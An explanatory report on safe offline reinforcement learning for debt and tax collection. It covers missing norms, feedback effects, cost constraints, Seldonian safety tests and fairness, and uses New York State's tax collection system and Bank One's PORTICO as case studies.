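Suppose that in 5 percent of cases, clerks phoned a debtor's sibling instead of the debtor. They did so only when the debtor had asked them to, for example because of a hearing problem. The software recorded "call to relative", but not the request.

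Even a program that only imitates the clerks will break their norm of phoning relatives only with the debtor's permission. It will phone relatives in 5 percent of cases, as the clerks did, but it has no record of who gave permission. Among debtors whose records look identical, 95 percent of those calls will therefore concern people who never gave it.

Most of the usual remedies fail because they do not distinguish the calls to relatives that debtors asked for from those they did not. A high threshold or deleting the rows stops all such calls, while a low threshold could make them routine. A limit on divergence does not correct a policy that makes these calls at the right frequency but in the wrong cases.

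Recent data could help if the office first added a column to its software for the debtor's request. The program could then distinguish the two kinds of case within a few months. But someone has to know why the clerks made these calls before the office can add the column.

### When norms have changed

For the first six years of the office's ten-year record, clerks made a fifth of their contacts by phone after nine in the evening. They stopped four years ago after complaints, but nobody recorded the reason. Late calls still make up 12 percent of contacts over the full ten years. If letters make up 60 percent, the ratio of late calls to letters is 0.2, which passes a threshold of 0.1. A program that maximises money will also favour late calls if people are more likely to be at home then.

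Using only recent data is the right reply here, although it has a cost. Keeping the last four years removes all the late calls but also 60 percent of the rows, which makes the standard errors of the estimates about 58 percent larger. The threshold also depends on where the analyst makes the cut:

| Years kept | Late calls as a share of contacts | Ratio to letters | At a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
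| last 4 | 0% | 0 | excluded |
| last 5 | 4% | 0.07 | excluded |
| last 6 | 6.7% | 0.11 | admitted |
| all 10 | 12% | 0.20 | admitted |

The cutoff year is easy to choose in this example because the clerks all stopped making late calls at the same time. If they had stopped gradually, or at different times in different branches, no single year would separate the old norm from the new one. Deleting only the late calls would preserve the rest of the old data, but the analyst would have to know that late calls are now unacceptable. A policy constrained to stay close to the ten-year average would still make some late calls.

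Norms can also change after training. Clerks who hear a complaint may change their behaviour the next day, but a fixed policy stays the same until someone retrains it. Once the program makes most of the decisions, recent data mostly records its own behaviour. If it has made late calls for two years, the latest files will show late calls as normal office practice, and retraining on those files would give the program's mistake better coverage than any alternative.

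### When people respond to the policy

A record shows how people responded to past decisions when they knew or guessed how the office behaved. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people change their plans when the policy changes. Machine learning researchers study a similar effect, called performative prediction, in which using a model changes the population whose behaviour it predicts.

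Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a video site where a celebrity's face in a preview image may at first be a good sign that people will click on a video. Once the site recommends videos on that basis, people who make poor videos add celebrities to their preview images, and the sign becomes less useful.

Debtors could react similarly to wage deductions. Clerks have ordered deductions for 10 percent of debtors, apparently without much pattern, and few debtors changed their plans because of the risk. If deductions became certain, some would move to jobs that pay cash. Suppose the average deduction brings in $53 - 30q$, where $q$ is the share of debtors who face one, and the office phones everyone else and collects 35 from each.

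| Share facing deductions | Average from a deduction | Average across all debtors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 36.5 |
| 26% | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| 30% | 44 | 37.7 |
| 100% | 23 | 23 |

Deductions have a value of 50 in the old record, so an ordinary program orders them for everyone, and the office collects 23 per case. The estimate was correct for the conditions under which clerks collected the data. A debtor who moves to cash work may also lose insurance and a pension.

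A threshold does not help, because deductions are well inside the support. Deleting rows does not help either, because no past row is wrong. A limit on divergence works much better. With the limit of 0.1 used earlier, deductions rise to about 26 percent, and the office collects nearly as much as it could with the best mix. Small changes give people less reason to react and let the office observe the reaction before making larger changes. This result depends on the invented numbers, and a small change could still cause a strong reaction if debtors learned exactly whom the program targets.

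Retraining on recent data can make the policy unstable. After a year of deductions for everyone, the average collected per case is 23, so the program switches to phone calls. Some debtors then return to ordinary jobs. If a few clerks still order deductions, these now bring in close to 53, and the next round of training switches everyone back to deductions. The office would alternate between collecting 23 and about 35 per case, although a steady mix would collect 37.7.

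Gilbert and colleagues warn that repeated retraining can cause complex dynamics of this kind. They also note that success in performative prediction means making a population highly predictable, which may conflict with other goals. A policy that gave debtors no way to avoid a deduction would make them easy to predict, but that would be a poor reason to prefer it.

### Reforms that nobody has tried

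Limits based on past behaviour also block changes that most people would welcome. Suppose the office has never offered early debt relief, such as cancelling part of a debt in the first month after someone loses a job. This might bring in more money by letting people pay the rest, and few debtors would object. But the limits would treat it the same as telling the neighbours, because the record contains no examples of either.

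In the earlier example of pessimistic value iteration, the penalty subtracts 100 from the estimated value of any action with no rows in the data, while the wage deduction has a penalised value of 40. Debt relief has no rows, so the policy would choose it only if its estimated value were above 140, although no recorded action averages more than 50. Reducing the penalty enough to make relief possible would also make the notice to the neighbours more likely.

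The harm from this caution is hard to see because the record contains no debtors whom relief helped. The harm is also greatest for people whom past decisions served badly. If clerks offered instalment plans in District B but never in District A, a strict support limit that treats the districts separately would keep the plans out of District A, even if they worked well elsewhere.

The tighter supervision of car lenders in 2013 shows that departing from past practice can be beneficial. Butler and colleagues found no accompanying reduction in access to credit, although lower rates could have led lenders to refuse more minority borrowers. Individual loans with low markups were already in the record, so a support limit would have allowed the change, but a tight limit on divergence from the old frequencies would have restricted it.

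The debt office could try relief on a small scale by offering it to 100 randomly chosen debtors who have recently lost their jobs. If it collects an average of 60 from each, the 100 new rows reduce the penalty from 100 to 10, and the penalised value of relief becomes 50, above the deduction's 40. A conservative method would then choose relief for similar debtors.

A trial of notices to the neighbours would reduce the penalty on notices in the same way. The office therefore has to decide, before it has any data on untried actions, which ones it is willing to test. A written rule can prohibit notices while still allowing a trial of debt relief.

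## Learning under written constraints and statistical safety tests

A written rule can prohibit notices to the employer and neighbours. But the invented office may also want to limit the harm from ordinary actions that it doesn't want to ban. Suppose one wage deduction in five leaves the debtor unable to pay the next month's rent, while letters and calls never do. The office keeps using deductions but decides that at most 7.5 percent of its cases may end in missed rent.

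### Maximising reward within a limit

A constrained decision process adds a cost $c$ to each row of the record and a limit $L$ on its expected total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le L$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the debtor misses the rent and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is 0.075. Letters, calls and deductions collect the usual averages of 20, 35 and 50. Ordering a deduction in every case would collect 50 per case, but 20 percent of cases would end in missed rent. The best policy within the limit orders deductions in 37.5 percent of cases, phones everyone else and collects an average of 40.6 per case.

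Many algorithms find such a policy by replacing the limit with a penalty. They maximise $r - \lambda c$, raising the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ when the expected cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. In the example, $\lambda$ settles at 75, because a deduction is then worth 50 − 0.2 × 75 = 35, the same as a call. The office would also collect 75 more if the limit allowed one more missed rent per hundred cases, because it could replace five calls with deductions.

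The price $\lambda$ doesn't measure how much missing the rent harms the debtor. If deductions brought in 65 instead of 50, $\lambda$ would rise to 150 and the policy would stay within the same limit, whereas a fixed penalty wouldn't adjust.

At the right penalty, a deduction and a call score equally, so the program has to choose between them at random to reach 37.5 percent. Debtors with identical files would then get different treatment. Rawat cites a general result that, with one constraint, the best policy may need to mix two fixed rules.

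Rawat also simulates a factory that can use cheap dirty energy or expensive clean energy under a carbon budget of 31.35. A learner without the constraint emitted 99.08 and earned 257.8. With an adjustable penalty on emissions, the learner emitted 28.44 on average and earned 178.4, compared with 186.4 for the exact solution. The standard error of its emissions over ten runs was 3.60, which implies a standard deviation of about 11, so some runs probably exceeded the budget. Unlike an offline learner, this one could try actions and observe the resulting emissions.

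### Bans, averages and probabilities

A limit on an average doesn't control who bears the harm. An average of one evening call per debtor could mean one call each, or ten calls to one debtor in ten and none to the rest. If the office wants to protect individuals, it has to limit the share of debtors who get more than a set number of calls.

| Constraint | Condition | Norms it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
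| Ban on an action | $\pi(a \mid s) = 0$ | the action is wrong whatever it brings in | telling the neighbours |
| Limit on an average | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le L$ | the total matters, often because something is scarce | account freezes, when one officer handles all the hardship cases |
| Limit on a probability | $P(C > m) \le p$ | very few people should bear a heavy burden | more than three calls in a week |

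In the table, $C$ is the total cost of a case. An analyst can turn a limit on a probability into a limit on an average by giving a case a cost of 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The limit on missed rent already has this form. To do the same for the calls, the analyst would also have to include the number of calls that week in the state.

Some methods aim for the stricter standard of no violation at any step. They have to recognise situations that are acceptable now but lead to a violation whatever action is taken. For example, if payroll has already processed a large deduction a week before the rent is due, no letter or call will help. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) finds these situations by listing every situation that contains no violation, removing those from which no action leads to another situation on the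 list, and repeating the removal until the list barely changes.

The proof that this works offline holds only if the people in the record took the safe way out with at least some minimum probability. If clerks could have cancelled the deduction but never did, the method may treat the situation as hopeless.

### How well safe offline methods keep to a limit

An offline program can estimate costs in the same way as rewards, by learning a second action value, $Q_c$, from the costs in the record:

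$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow c + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_c(s',a')$$

The standard test is DSRL, a collection of 38 simulated robot and driving tasks that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Every dataset has cost labels. The benchmark divides a policy's average cost by the limit, so a score above 1 means the policy exceeded the limit.

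The 2023 results cover 23 representative tasks and seven methods. Two of the methods imitate recorded runs, one using all of them and the other only those that stayed within the cost limit. CDT is a sequence model that receives a target reward and a cost limit. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to the conservative methods BCQ and BEAR. COptiDICE works with the share of time a policy spends on each state and action. CPQ, from *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.

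More recent methods do much better. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) discards every run that exceeded the limit, relabels the rest so that they all start with the same cost budget, and trains a sequence model to imitate them.

| Method | Tasks on which average cost broke the limit |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all runs | 17 of 23 |
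| BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE | 16 of 23 each |
| CPQ | 12 of 23 |
| CDT | 10 of 23 |
| Imitation of compliant runs only | 4 of 23 |
| Su and colleagues, 2025 | 3 of 38 |
| Wang and Zhang, 2026 | 0 of 17 |

The method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also met the limits on every task tested. The newest methods were tested on different sets of tasks, so these counts can't be used to rank them. Wang and Zhang, for example, left out the Safety Gymnasium tasks, which make up more than half of the benchmark.

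In 2023, copying only the compliant runs kept to the limits more often than any of the more elaborate methods. It generally earned less reward than CDT, but it didn't depend on a cost estimate that could be wrong. Su and colleagues' method also begins by discarding the runs that broke the limit, so both methods need cost labels to identify those runs.

A policy that scores within the limit can still commit many violations. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists limits of 20, 40 and 80 units of cost per run in Safety Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. The benchmark score is an average over all three limits, so a policy could exceed the strictest one and still pass.

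### When an unseen violation looks harmless

The program selects actions with high estimated rewards and low estimated costs, so it favours actions whose cost it has underestimated. This is the optimiser's curse with the sign reversed. For example, an action that harms one debtor in ten has a 59 percent chance of showing no harm in five recorded uses.

An error in the cost can do more damage than an equal error in the reward. If every reward estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions doesn't change. But the program compares costs with a fixed limit, so if every cost estimate is too low, it can break the limit while appearing to comply. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes a similar point and proposes training several cost models, then using the average of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises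 the estimated cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions, much as CPQ does. Such corrections are hard to get right. In the 2023 comparison, CPQ's cost was more than twelve times the limit on one task, while on the driving tasks it had almost no cost but also earned almost no reward.

A record of people who always behaved well is the worst case for a cost model. Suppose the office adds a column for breaches of debtors' privacy, and every entry is zero because its staff never told the neighbours about a debt. A model fitted to that column will predict zero for letters, calls and deductions, and probably for notices too. Training several models may not help, because they can all learn to predict zero. The multiplier then stays at zero, and a program without other protection sends notices because they are predicted to bring in 65.

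In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed all the unsafe data from 17 Safety Gymnasium datasets and trained existing methods on what was left. Then they added a description of the safety rule in ordinary language, which a language model turned into a cost function. A learned model of the robot's movements generated simulated violations for the program to learn from. A policy counted as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per run.

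| Learner | Safe tasks without the rule | Safe tasks with the rule | Average reward without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50, 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38, 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38, 0.19 |

Without the rule, FISOR's average cost was about 107 per run. Even a policy that simply imitated the violation-free data was not safe on any of the 17 tasks. The researchers had removed the violations but left in some of the steps leading up to them, so a policy that copied an acceptable step could go straight on to a violation.

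The written rule made a large difference but greatly reduced reward. Xue and colleagues also kept 100 real violations per task to check the language model's cost function, and safety was poor when they skipped this check.

### Testing a policy before using it

Instead of trusting the cost estimate that shaped the policy, an office can test the finished policy on cases that the program hasn't seen. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms with such a guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure $g$ that is above zero when a policy is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure rate $\delta$. The algorithm must then satisfy

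$$\Pr\big(g(\pi_D) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\pi_D$ is the policy it returns from the record $D$. For the office, $g$ is the policy's true rate of missed rent minus 0.075, and $\delta$ might be 0.05.

The algorithm splits the record in two. It uses one part to propose a single policy that should earn a high reward and pass the test. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on $g$ from the other part. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

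Say the office uses 400 of its 1,000 cases for the proposal and 600 for the test. A policy with 37.5 percent deductions would be exactly at the limit and would almost never pass, so the algorithm proposes 25 percent deductions and 75 percent calls. The staff ordered deductions in 10 percent of cases and made calls in 30 percent, so importance weighting counts each of these cases 2.5 times. Twelve of the 600 test cases are deductions that led to missed rent. The estimated rate for the new policy is therefore 12 × 2.5 / 600, or 5 percent, but the upper bound depends on the statistical method:

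| Method | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 7.4% | return the policy |
| Exact binomial | just over 8% | no solution found |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 17.5% | no solution found |

Student's t assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful with only twelve harmful cases. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the cases be independent and that each weighted value lie between 0 and 2.5, but the office would need about 15,000 test cases for this policy to pass. The analyst has to choose the method before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick the one that lets the policy pass.

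Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. An ordinary learner often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could safely improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. Its constraint was that the new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than the old policy did. If the office used the same kind of constraint, a policy could pass while doing as much harm as the clerks already did.

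### Fairness as a constraint

The same test works for fairness if someone can define fairness as a number. Thomas and colleagues used the entrance exam scores of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict their university grades. On average, standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. The Seldonian versions kept the gap between the two average errors within 0.05, with a probability of about 95 percent. In a related test with five definitions of fairness, two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition, while the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five.

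*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), by Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, extends such guarantees from predictions to single decisions learned from recorded data.

Fairness tests can need more data because they compare groups. Suppose the office has two branches and wants their rates of missed rent to differ by no more than 3 percentage points. With 300 test cases from each branch and the same proposed policy, the office could use Student's t to confirm only that the gap is below 4.7 points, even if the estimated rates were identical. Confirming a gap below 3 points would take about 1,500 test cases in total. The office also has to know each debtor's group, which is a problem if the norm concerns race and the files don't record it.

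### What a 95 percent guarantee covers

The 95 percent refers to the reliability of the whole procedure, not the share of debtors who avoid harm. If many offices with the same kind of cases ran the procedure on their own records, no more than about 5 percent of the offices would get a policy that breaks the limit. A policy that passes the office's test can still leave up to 7.5 percent of debtors unable to pay the rent.

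The guarantee also does not mean that a policy that passes the test has a 95 percent chance of being acceptable. Suppose 100 offices propose policies that all break the limit. About 95 offices get "no solution found", and the other five get policies that are all unacceptable. The guarantee still holds, because only five of the 100 offices received a bad policy.

Repeating the test weakens the guarantee. If the office retrains every month with new data, the chance of at least one bad policy in a year can reach 46 percent, assuming the tests are independent. If an analyst reacts to "no solution found" by trying ten more policies on the same 600 cases, the chance that a bad one passes can be as high as 50 percent. A smaller $\delta$ for each test can fix this, but each test then needs more data.

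The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the recorded ones. If debtors change jobs to avoid deductions, or rents rise, the test cases no longer represent the people the policy will affect.

### What the office needs first

Somebody has to write the norm down. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't deal with undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Algorithms can infer candidate prohibitions from what people avoided, but a person still has to approve them.

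The record also needs cost labels. The office's accounts don't show who missed the rent, so somebody would have to ask debtors or their landlords. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) reduces this work by having an expert mark only the first unsafe step in each case, then estimating how much each step contributed. Several methods got much worse when Liu, Guo and colleagues mislabeled some high-cost runs as low-cost and raised their rewards. Something similar could happen if clerks leave their violations out of the files.

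Without coverage, the safety test can approve the wrong policy. Suppose the program relies on the estimate of 65 and proposes sending a notice in every case. None of the 600 test cases contains a notice, so importance weighting gives all of them a weight of zero. The estimated rate of missed rent, the standard deviation, and the upper bound from Student's t are then all zero, and the policy passes. The analyst can prevent this by rejecting any policy that uses actions outside the support, or by checking that the weights average about 1.

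Even with good coverage, the test can give the wrong result if past decisions depended on information missing from the records. In the earlier group of debtors, half had spare cash that only the clerks knew about. Clerks ordered deductions for 300 debtors with cash and 150 without. Suppose a deduction causes missed rent for 40 percent of those without cash and for none of the others. The recorded rate is then 60 out of 450, or 13.3 percent, but ordering deductions for everyone would produce a rate of 20 percent. If the limit is 15 percent, a policy of deductions for everyone becomes more likely to pass as the office collects more data, because the estimate settles near 13.3 percent. Testing against the worst case from a sensitivity analysis would be safer.

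### When a ban is enough

Banning notices to the neighbours is the simplest and most reliable way to handle the action that has caused most of the trouble in this example. The office removes the notice from the program's list of actions, both in training and in use, and makes the software reject any address except the debtor's own. This requires a written rule but no cost labels, data coverage or assumption about hidden factors, and the office doesn't have to estimate how much harm a notice would do or how much money it would bring in.

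The software can check compliance with many other debt collection norms before it acts. It can count the calls to a debtor that week, check the time before phoning, and block calls to a relative unless the file contains the debtor's request. New York's tax department also built written rules into its system. Such a rule works only if the software can recognise the action, so a ban on "notices" does not block a "third-party notification" that someone later adds to the list of available actions.

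Missed rent is different because it is a consequence, which the office can't remove from a list of actions. The office could replace the limit with a rule about its own conduct, such as never withholding more than 5 percent of wages. The software could enforce that rule without estimates, but the rule would take less than some debtors could afford and still leave others short of the rent.

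## Deployed systems in tax collection and consumer credit

New York State's tax department began using a learned collection policy with built-in written rules in December 2009. Several years earlier, Bank One, a large American bank, had derived a policy for its credit cards from past records. In both cases, people specified which actions the program could take rather than having it infer them from the records.

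### How New York collected taxes before 2009

Between 1995 and 2005, the department moved most of its collection work from visits to a call centre, cut its staff by 30 percent and doubled its annual collections to just under $1 billion. But according to Miller and colleagues, it used the same process for nearly everyone, whether they had always paid on time before or had needed enforcement several times. Every case in the call centre began with a phone call. If that failed, staff filed a warrant, a legal claim on the debtor's property, and then took money from the debtor's bank account (a levy) or wages.

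The department began discussing a new system with IBM in 2005. It wanted to treat debtors differently, for example by not relying on phone calls for people who rarely responded to them. The old process made this harder to learn from the record, because if nearly every file starts with a call, few files show what happens when staff skip it.

### Actions, data and the learner

The developers built histories for over two million taxpayers. They usually trained on a couple of hundred thousand of these histories, each with five to ten rows, which made about a million rows. The roughly 200 features included total debt, the number of bankruptcy filings, payments since the last action and days since the last warrant.

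The program could choose from eleven actions. Abe and colleagues list the staff time each one takes and a daily cap:

| Action | Staff hours | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Phone call | 0.14 | 2,000 |
| Warrant | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Wage garnishment | 0.01 | 10 |
| Levy | 0.09 | 5,000 |
| Field visit | 0.625 | 5,000 |
| Transfer to one of four kinds of specialised unit | 0 | 100 to 5,910 |
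| No action | 0 | 100,000 |

The call centre had 225 staff hours a day, enough for about 1,600 calls if staff did nothing else, so staff time limited calls before the cap did. The cap did limit wage garnishments, because ten of them take only six minutes. A cap like this prevents a program from making a rare action routine.

The learner divided taxpayers into segments and used linear regression to estimate what each action was worth in each segment. It then chose the number of cases $M(x,a)$ in segment $x$ that should get action $a$, so as to maximise

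$$\sum_x \sum_a R(x,a)\,M(x,a)$$

within the available hours and the caps. Here $R(x,a)$ is the estimated long-term value of one more use of the action. The learner solved this problem again on every pass through the data, and used the solution where an ordinary Bellman update would take the maximum. The value of a warrant therefore depended on whether staff would have time for the levy that might follow.

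The time between decisions varied, so the system learned each action's "advantage", which is the action's value minus the best action's value, all divided by the time until the next decision.

In one segment, debtors had no warrant yet, but each had at least one known source of money the state could levy. The program recommended 5,103 warrants and no action in 152 cases. Abe and colleagues take this as a sign that the program accounted for the later effects of its recommendations.

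### Rules that remove actions

Before the optimiser chose an action, a separate program checked each case against about 300 legal and business rules written by the system's users. It marked every action as allowed or not allowed for that taxpayer at that time. Rule 2601, for example, prohibits a levy unless the taxpayer has "at least one perfected warrant", meaning a warrant whose filing is complete. Other rules prohibit letters to people with an active promise to pay within 30 days and letters to invalid addresses.

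The table applies these three rules to invented taxpayers:

| Taxpayer | Letter | Phone call | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid address, no warrant, no promise to pay | allowed | allowed | removed |
| valid address, perfected warrant, active promise to pay | removed | allowed | allowed |
| invalid address, no warrant, no promise to pay | removed | allowed | removed |

Such rules block only the actions they name, as the second row shows. On its own, the promise to pay blocks a letter but not a levy, which most people would find much worse. The department would need another rule to block the levy, and the full catalogue may well contain one.

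The optimiser grouped cases that had the same list of allowed actions and chose only from that list, both in training and in use. Because the restriction applied during training, a prohibited levy could not inflate the estimated value of earlier decisions the way the notice to the neighbours did in the invented office.

Abe and colleagues used data from a charity's mailings and from the department store Saks Fifth Avenue to compare a learner that took limits on resources into account throughout with one that applied them only when allocating actions. The first did better in later rounds of training on both datasets. On the charity data, the difference was about 4 percent of the old policy's reward. The limits were on the number of actions, so the comparison doesn't directly test legal rules.

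### Testing the policy on old records

Before the system had produced any results, its developers estimated its value by importance weighting. The new policy's estimated value was much higher than that of the department's past practice, and it rose steadily over six rounds of training.

The weights depend on the old policy's probabilities, which nobody had recorded, so the developers estimated them. They counted how often staff took each action in each segment and applied a Laplace correction, which adds one to every count. Suppose a segment has 1,000 rows and staff ordered a levy in one of them. With eleven possible actions, the estimated probability of a levy is 2/1,011, about twice the actual frequency, so that row gets only about half the weight it should. An action that staff never took gets a probability of 1/1,011 and appears to be inside the support, even though it has no recorded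 outcomes and its estimated value is zero.

The estimate also assumes that everyone in a segment had the same chance of each action. If staff used information outside the 200 features to decide whom to levy, the result is confounded.

A less obvious weakness is that the calculation changes only one decision at a time. It estimates what would happen if the new policy chose the next action and the old policy chose all later ones. This avoids the unstable products of weights that arise over long sequences, but it doesn't measure the value of following the new policy throughout. For example, if the new policy would use levies better later on, the estimated value of a warrant doesn't include that gain.

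### The first year

Collections rose by $83 million, or 8 percent, from 2009 to 2010. The department filed 9 percent fewer warrants and served 3 percent fewer levies, but it collected 22 percent more per warrant and 11 percent more per levy.

The increase in revenue per action is weaker evidence than it looks. If the department had simply stopped filing the 9 percent of warrants that brought in nothing, revenue per warrant would have risen by about 10 percent without any extra money. The total of $83 million is more informative, but how much of it came from the system depends on what would have happened without it:

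| Growth without the system | Basis | Increase due to the system |
|---|---|---|
| about 0% | the department's forecast for 2010 | about $83 million |
| 2 to 4% | usual growth in recent years | $43 to $63 million |
| 6% | growth in 2009 | $22 million |

Miller and colleagues estimate the first-year gain at $40 to $50 million. They give good reasons why 2010 should have been a difficult year. The economy was weak, the call centre was short of staff until October, and 2009 had been unusually successful because banks had begun matching their account holders against the state's list of debtors. But the bank matching also shows that one administrative change unrelated to the learner can noticeably increase a year's revenue.

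The new system also included software that automated much of the work. Each week it handled over 30,000 actions and sent more than 8,000 pieces of work to staff. Some of the gain could have come from faster processing, even if the learned policy was no better than the old rules.

Eight of the paper's twelve authors worked at IBM and three at the tax department. Route Fifty's *Tax evaders beware* (2010) reported that IBM had begun selling the system as the Tax Collections Optimizer, so the company also had a commercial interest in the result. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but the published accounts include no independent check of them.

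The before-and-after comparison shows that the department could run such a system on a large scale and that revenue rose while it used its harshest measures less often, but it doesn't show how much the learned policy contributed. The system could run two models side by side until one proved better, so the department could have run a better test by keeping a random group of debtors on the old rules and comparing the two groups. It would also have needed to ask debtors about hardship, since counts of warrants and levies don't show whether the people who still faced them could afford to pay.

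### Bank One's credit cards

*Managing Credit Lines and Prices for Bank One Credit Cards* (Margaret Trench and colleagues, 2003) describes PORTICO, the system Bank One used to choose credit limits and interest rates for existing card holders. The system used past purchases, payments, profits and missed payments to find the changes that would bring in the most profit over time. According to Khraishi and Okhrati, it considered only higher credit limits and lower interest rates.

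In their patent application *Method and system for enhancing credit line management*, Trench, Pederson and colleagues (2004) describe a method that used 18 months of data on three million accounts, which gave 51 million month-to-month changes. Each account's state consisted of its credit limit, its interest rate and six measures of the customer's behaviour. This made 28,800 possible states, which they reduced to fewer than 14,000 by merging those with little data.

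They removed the months in which the bank changed an account's limit or rate, although those months held the only direct evidence of what such a change does. Instead, they assumed that a customer whose limit went up would start to behave like customers who already had the higher limit and matched the customer on the six measures. If the new limit put the customer in a state they had eliminated by merging, the model used a nearby state.

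They did this because changes were rare and customers could take several months to respond. But the bank presumably gave higher limits to customers it trusted more. If that trust was based on information beyond the six measures, the model would overestimate the benefit of raising other customers' limits. This is the same error as expecting wage deductions to work as well on debtors without spare cash as on those who have it.

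The application's reported 12.5 percent improvement in the long-term value of the accounts is the model's own estimate. The developers found that the model's predictions fitted the data well for accounts whose terms stayed the same. That check provides little evidence about the effect of changing a limit or a rate, which was supposed to produce the improvement.

Bank One also ran benchmark tests for more than a year, and PORTICO outperformed the bank's existing method. According to the 2003 paper, PORTICO "may increase annual profits by over $75 million", or about 5 percent. If the bank assigned accounts to the two methods at random, these tests are better evidence than New York's before-and-after comparison.

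### Permission that did not come from the record

According to the patent application, most price changes in the industry raised the interest rate, usually after a late payment, and existing processes had no policy for reducing rates. A program that stayed close to past changes would therefore have favoured increases. Bank One's PORTICO instead favoured reductions, because the restrictions people had set allowed them and excluded increases.

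The method could handle both increases and decreases, so the restriction was a choice. The application also limited each change to one or two steps and allowed no further increases for customers with the highest limits. Other business rules, such as refusing a higher limit to customers likely to default, applied only after the optimisation. Unlike New York's rules, these did not change the model's value estimates, so the estimated value of a customer's account could include gains from an increase that the bank would never approve.

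New York's list of eleven actions also restricted what the program could do. Telling a debtor's neighbours about the debt was not on the list, so the program could not choose it, however much money it might have brought in. A team of 5 to 15 staff checked the rules and the recommended allocations.

Neither organisation chose written limits over conservative methods such as BCQ and CQL, which appeared about a decade after New York's system went into use. The two cases show that written limits were workable on a large scale, but not that they work better than conservative methods. The limits also did not remove extrapolation error among the permitted actions. Bank One could still overestimate the value of a higher credit limit, and New York the value of skipping a phone call.

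Later researchers have treated such limits as a simplification to overcome. Khraishi and Okhrati, for example, list as an improvement that their algorithm for pricing car loans is not restricted to price cuts. They tested it on historical and synthetic data but not on live applicants.

People can also set constraints on a policy that others consider wrong. Bank One treated raising a credit limit as a safe action to automate, but an increase can lead someone already in debt to borrow more. *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (2026) reports that Australia prohibits banks from raising limits unasked, Canada requires the customer's consent, and the UK restricts increases for people who have been in debt for more than a year. In the United States, 12 percent of cards get an increase each year. A policy that stayed close to American records would keep making increases that Australia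 bans.

### What became of the systems

It is unclear whether New York's collection learner is still running. The tax department's internal name for the project, the Case Identification and Selection System, was still in use in 2019. However, the system Carzo and Dence (2019) describe under that name in *The Ins and Outs of Using Data in Audit Operations* uses business rules and predictive models to select tax returns for audit, which is a different task from choosing how to collect a debt.

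State law now requires a yearly public inventory of automated decision-making tools (New York State Senate, *Automated decision-making tool inventory*). The state published the *NYS AI Systems Inventory* in September 2025, but an agency may still be using a system that the inventory doesn't list. According to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026), the inventory excluded back-office and purely internal tools, and nobody had independently validated it. It also omitted facial recognition software that the state's motor vehicle department has used since 2010.

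Bank One merged with JPMorgan Chase in 2004. JPMorgan Chase's patent *Method and system for enhancing credit line management* (2011) is now inactive, but this doesn't show whether the bank still uses the method.

Banks use software to optimise credit limits. FICO's *How HSBC UK Grew Credit Card Spend 15% Without Increasing Risk* describes a system that helps HSBC UK decide which customers should get a higher limit. FICO's *How Decision Optimization Improves Credit Line Management* describes how the Turkish bank Akbank models the effect of each possible limit on a customer and chooses the most profitable offer that complies with regulations. FICO, which sells the software, credits it with a 129 percent increase in profit at Akbank. Neither account establishes that the bank learns its policy by offline reinforcement learning, because a model that predicts the result of a single offer can recommend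 a credit limit without estimating the value of a sequence of decisions.
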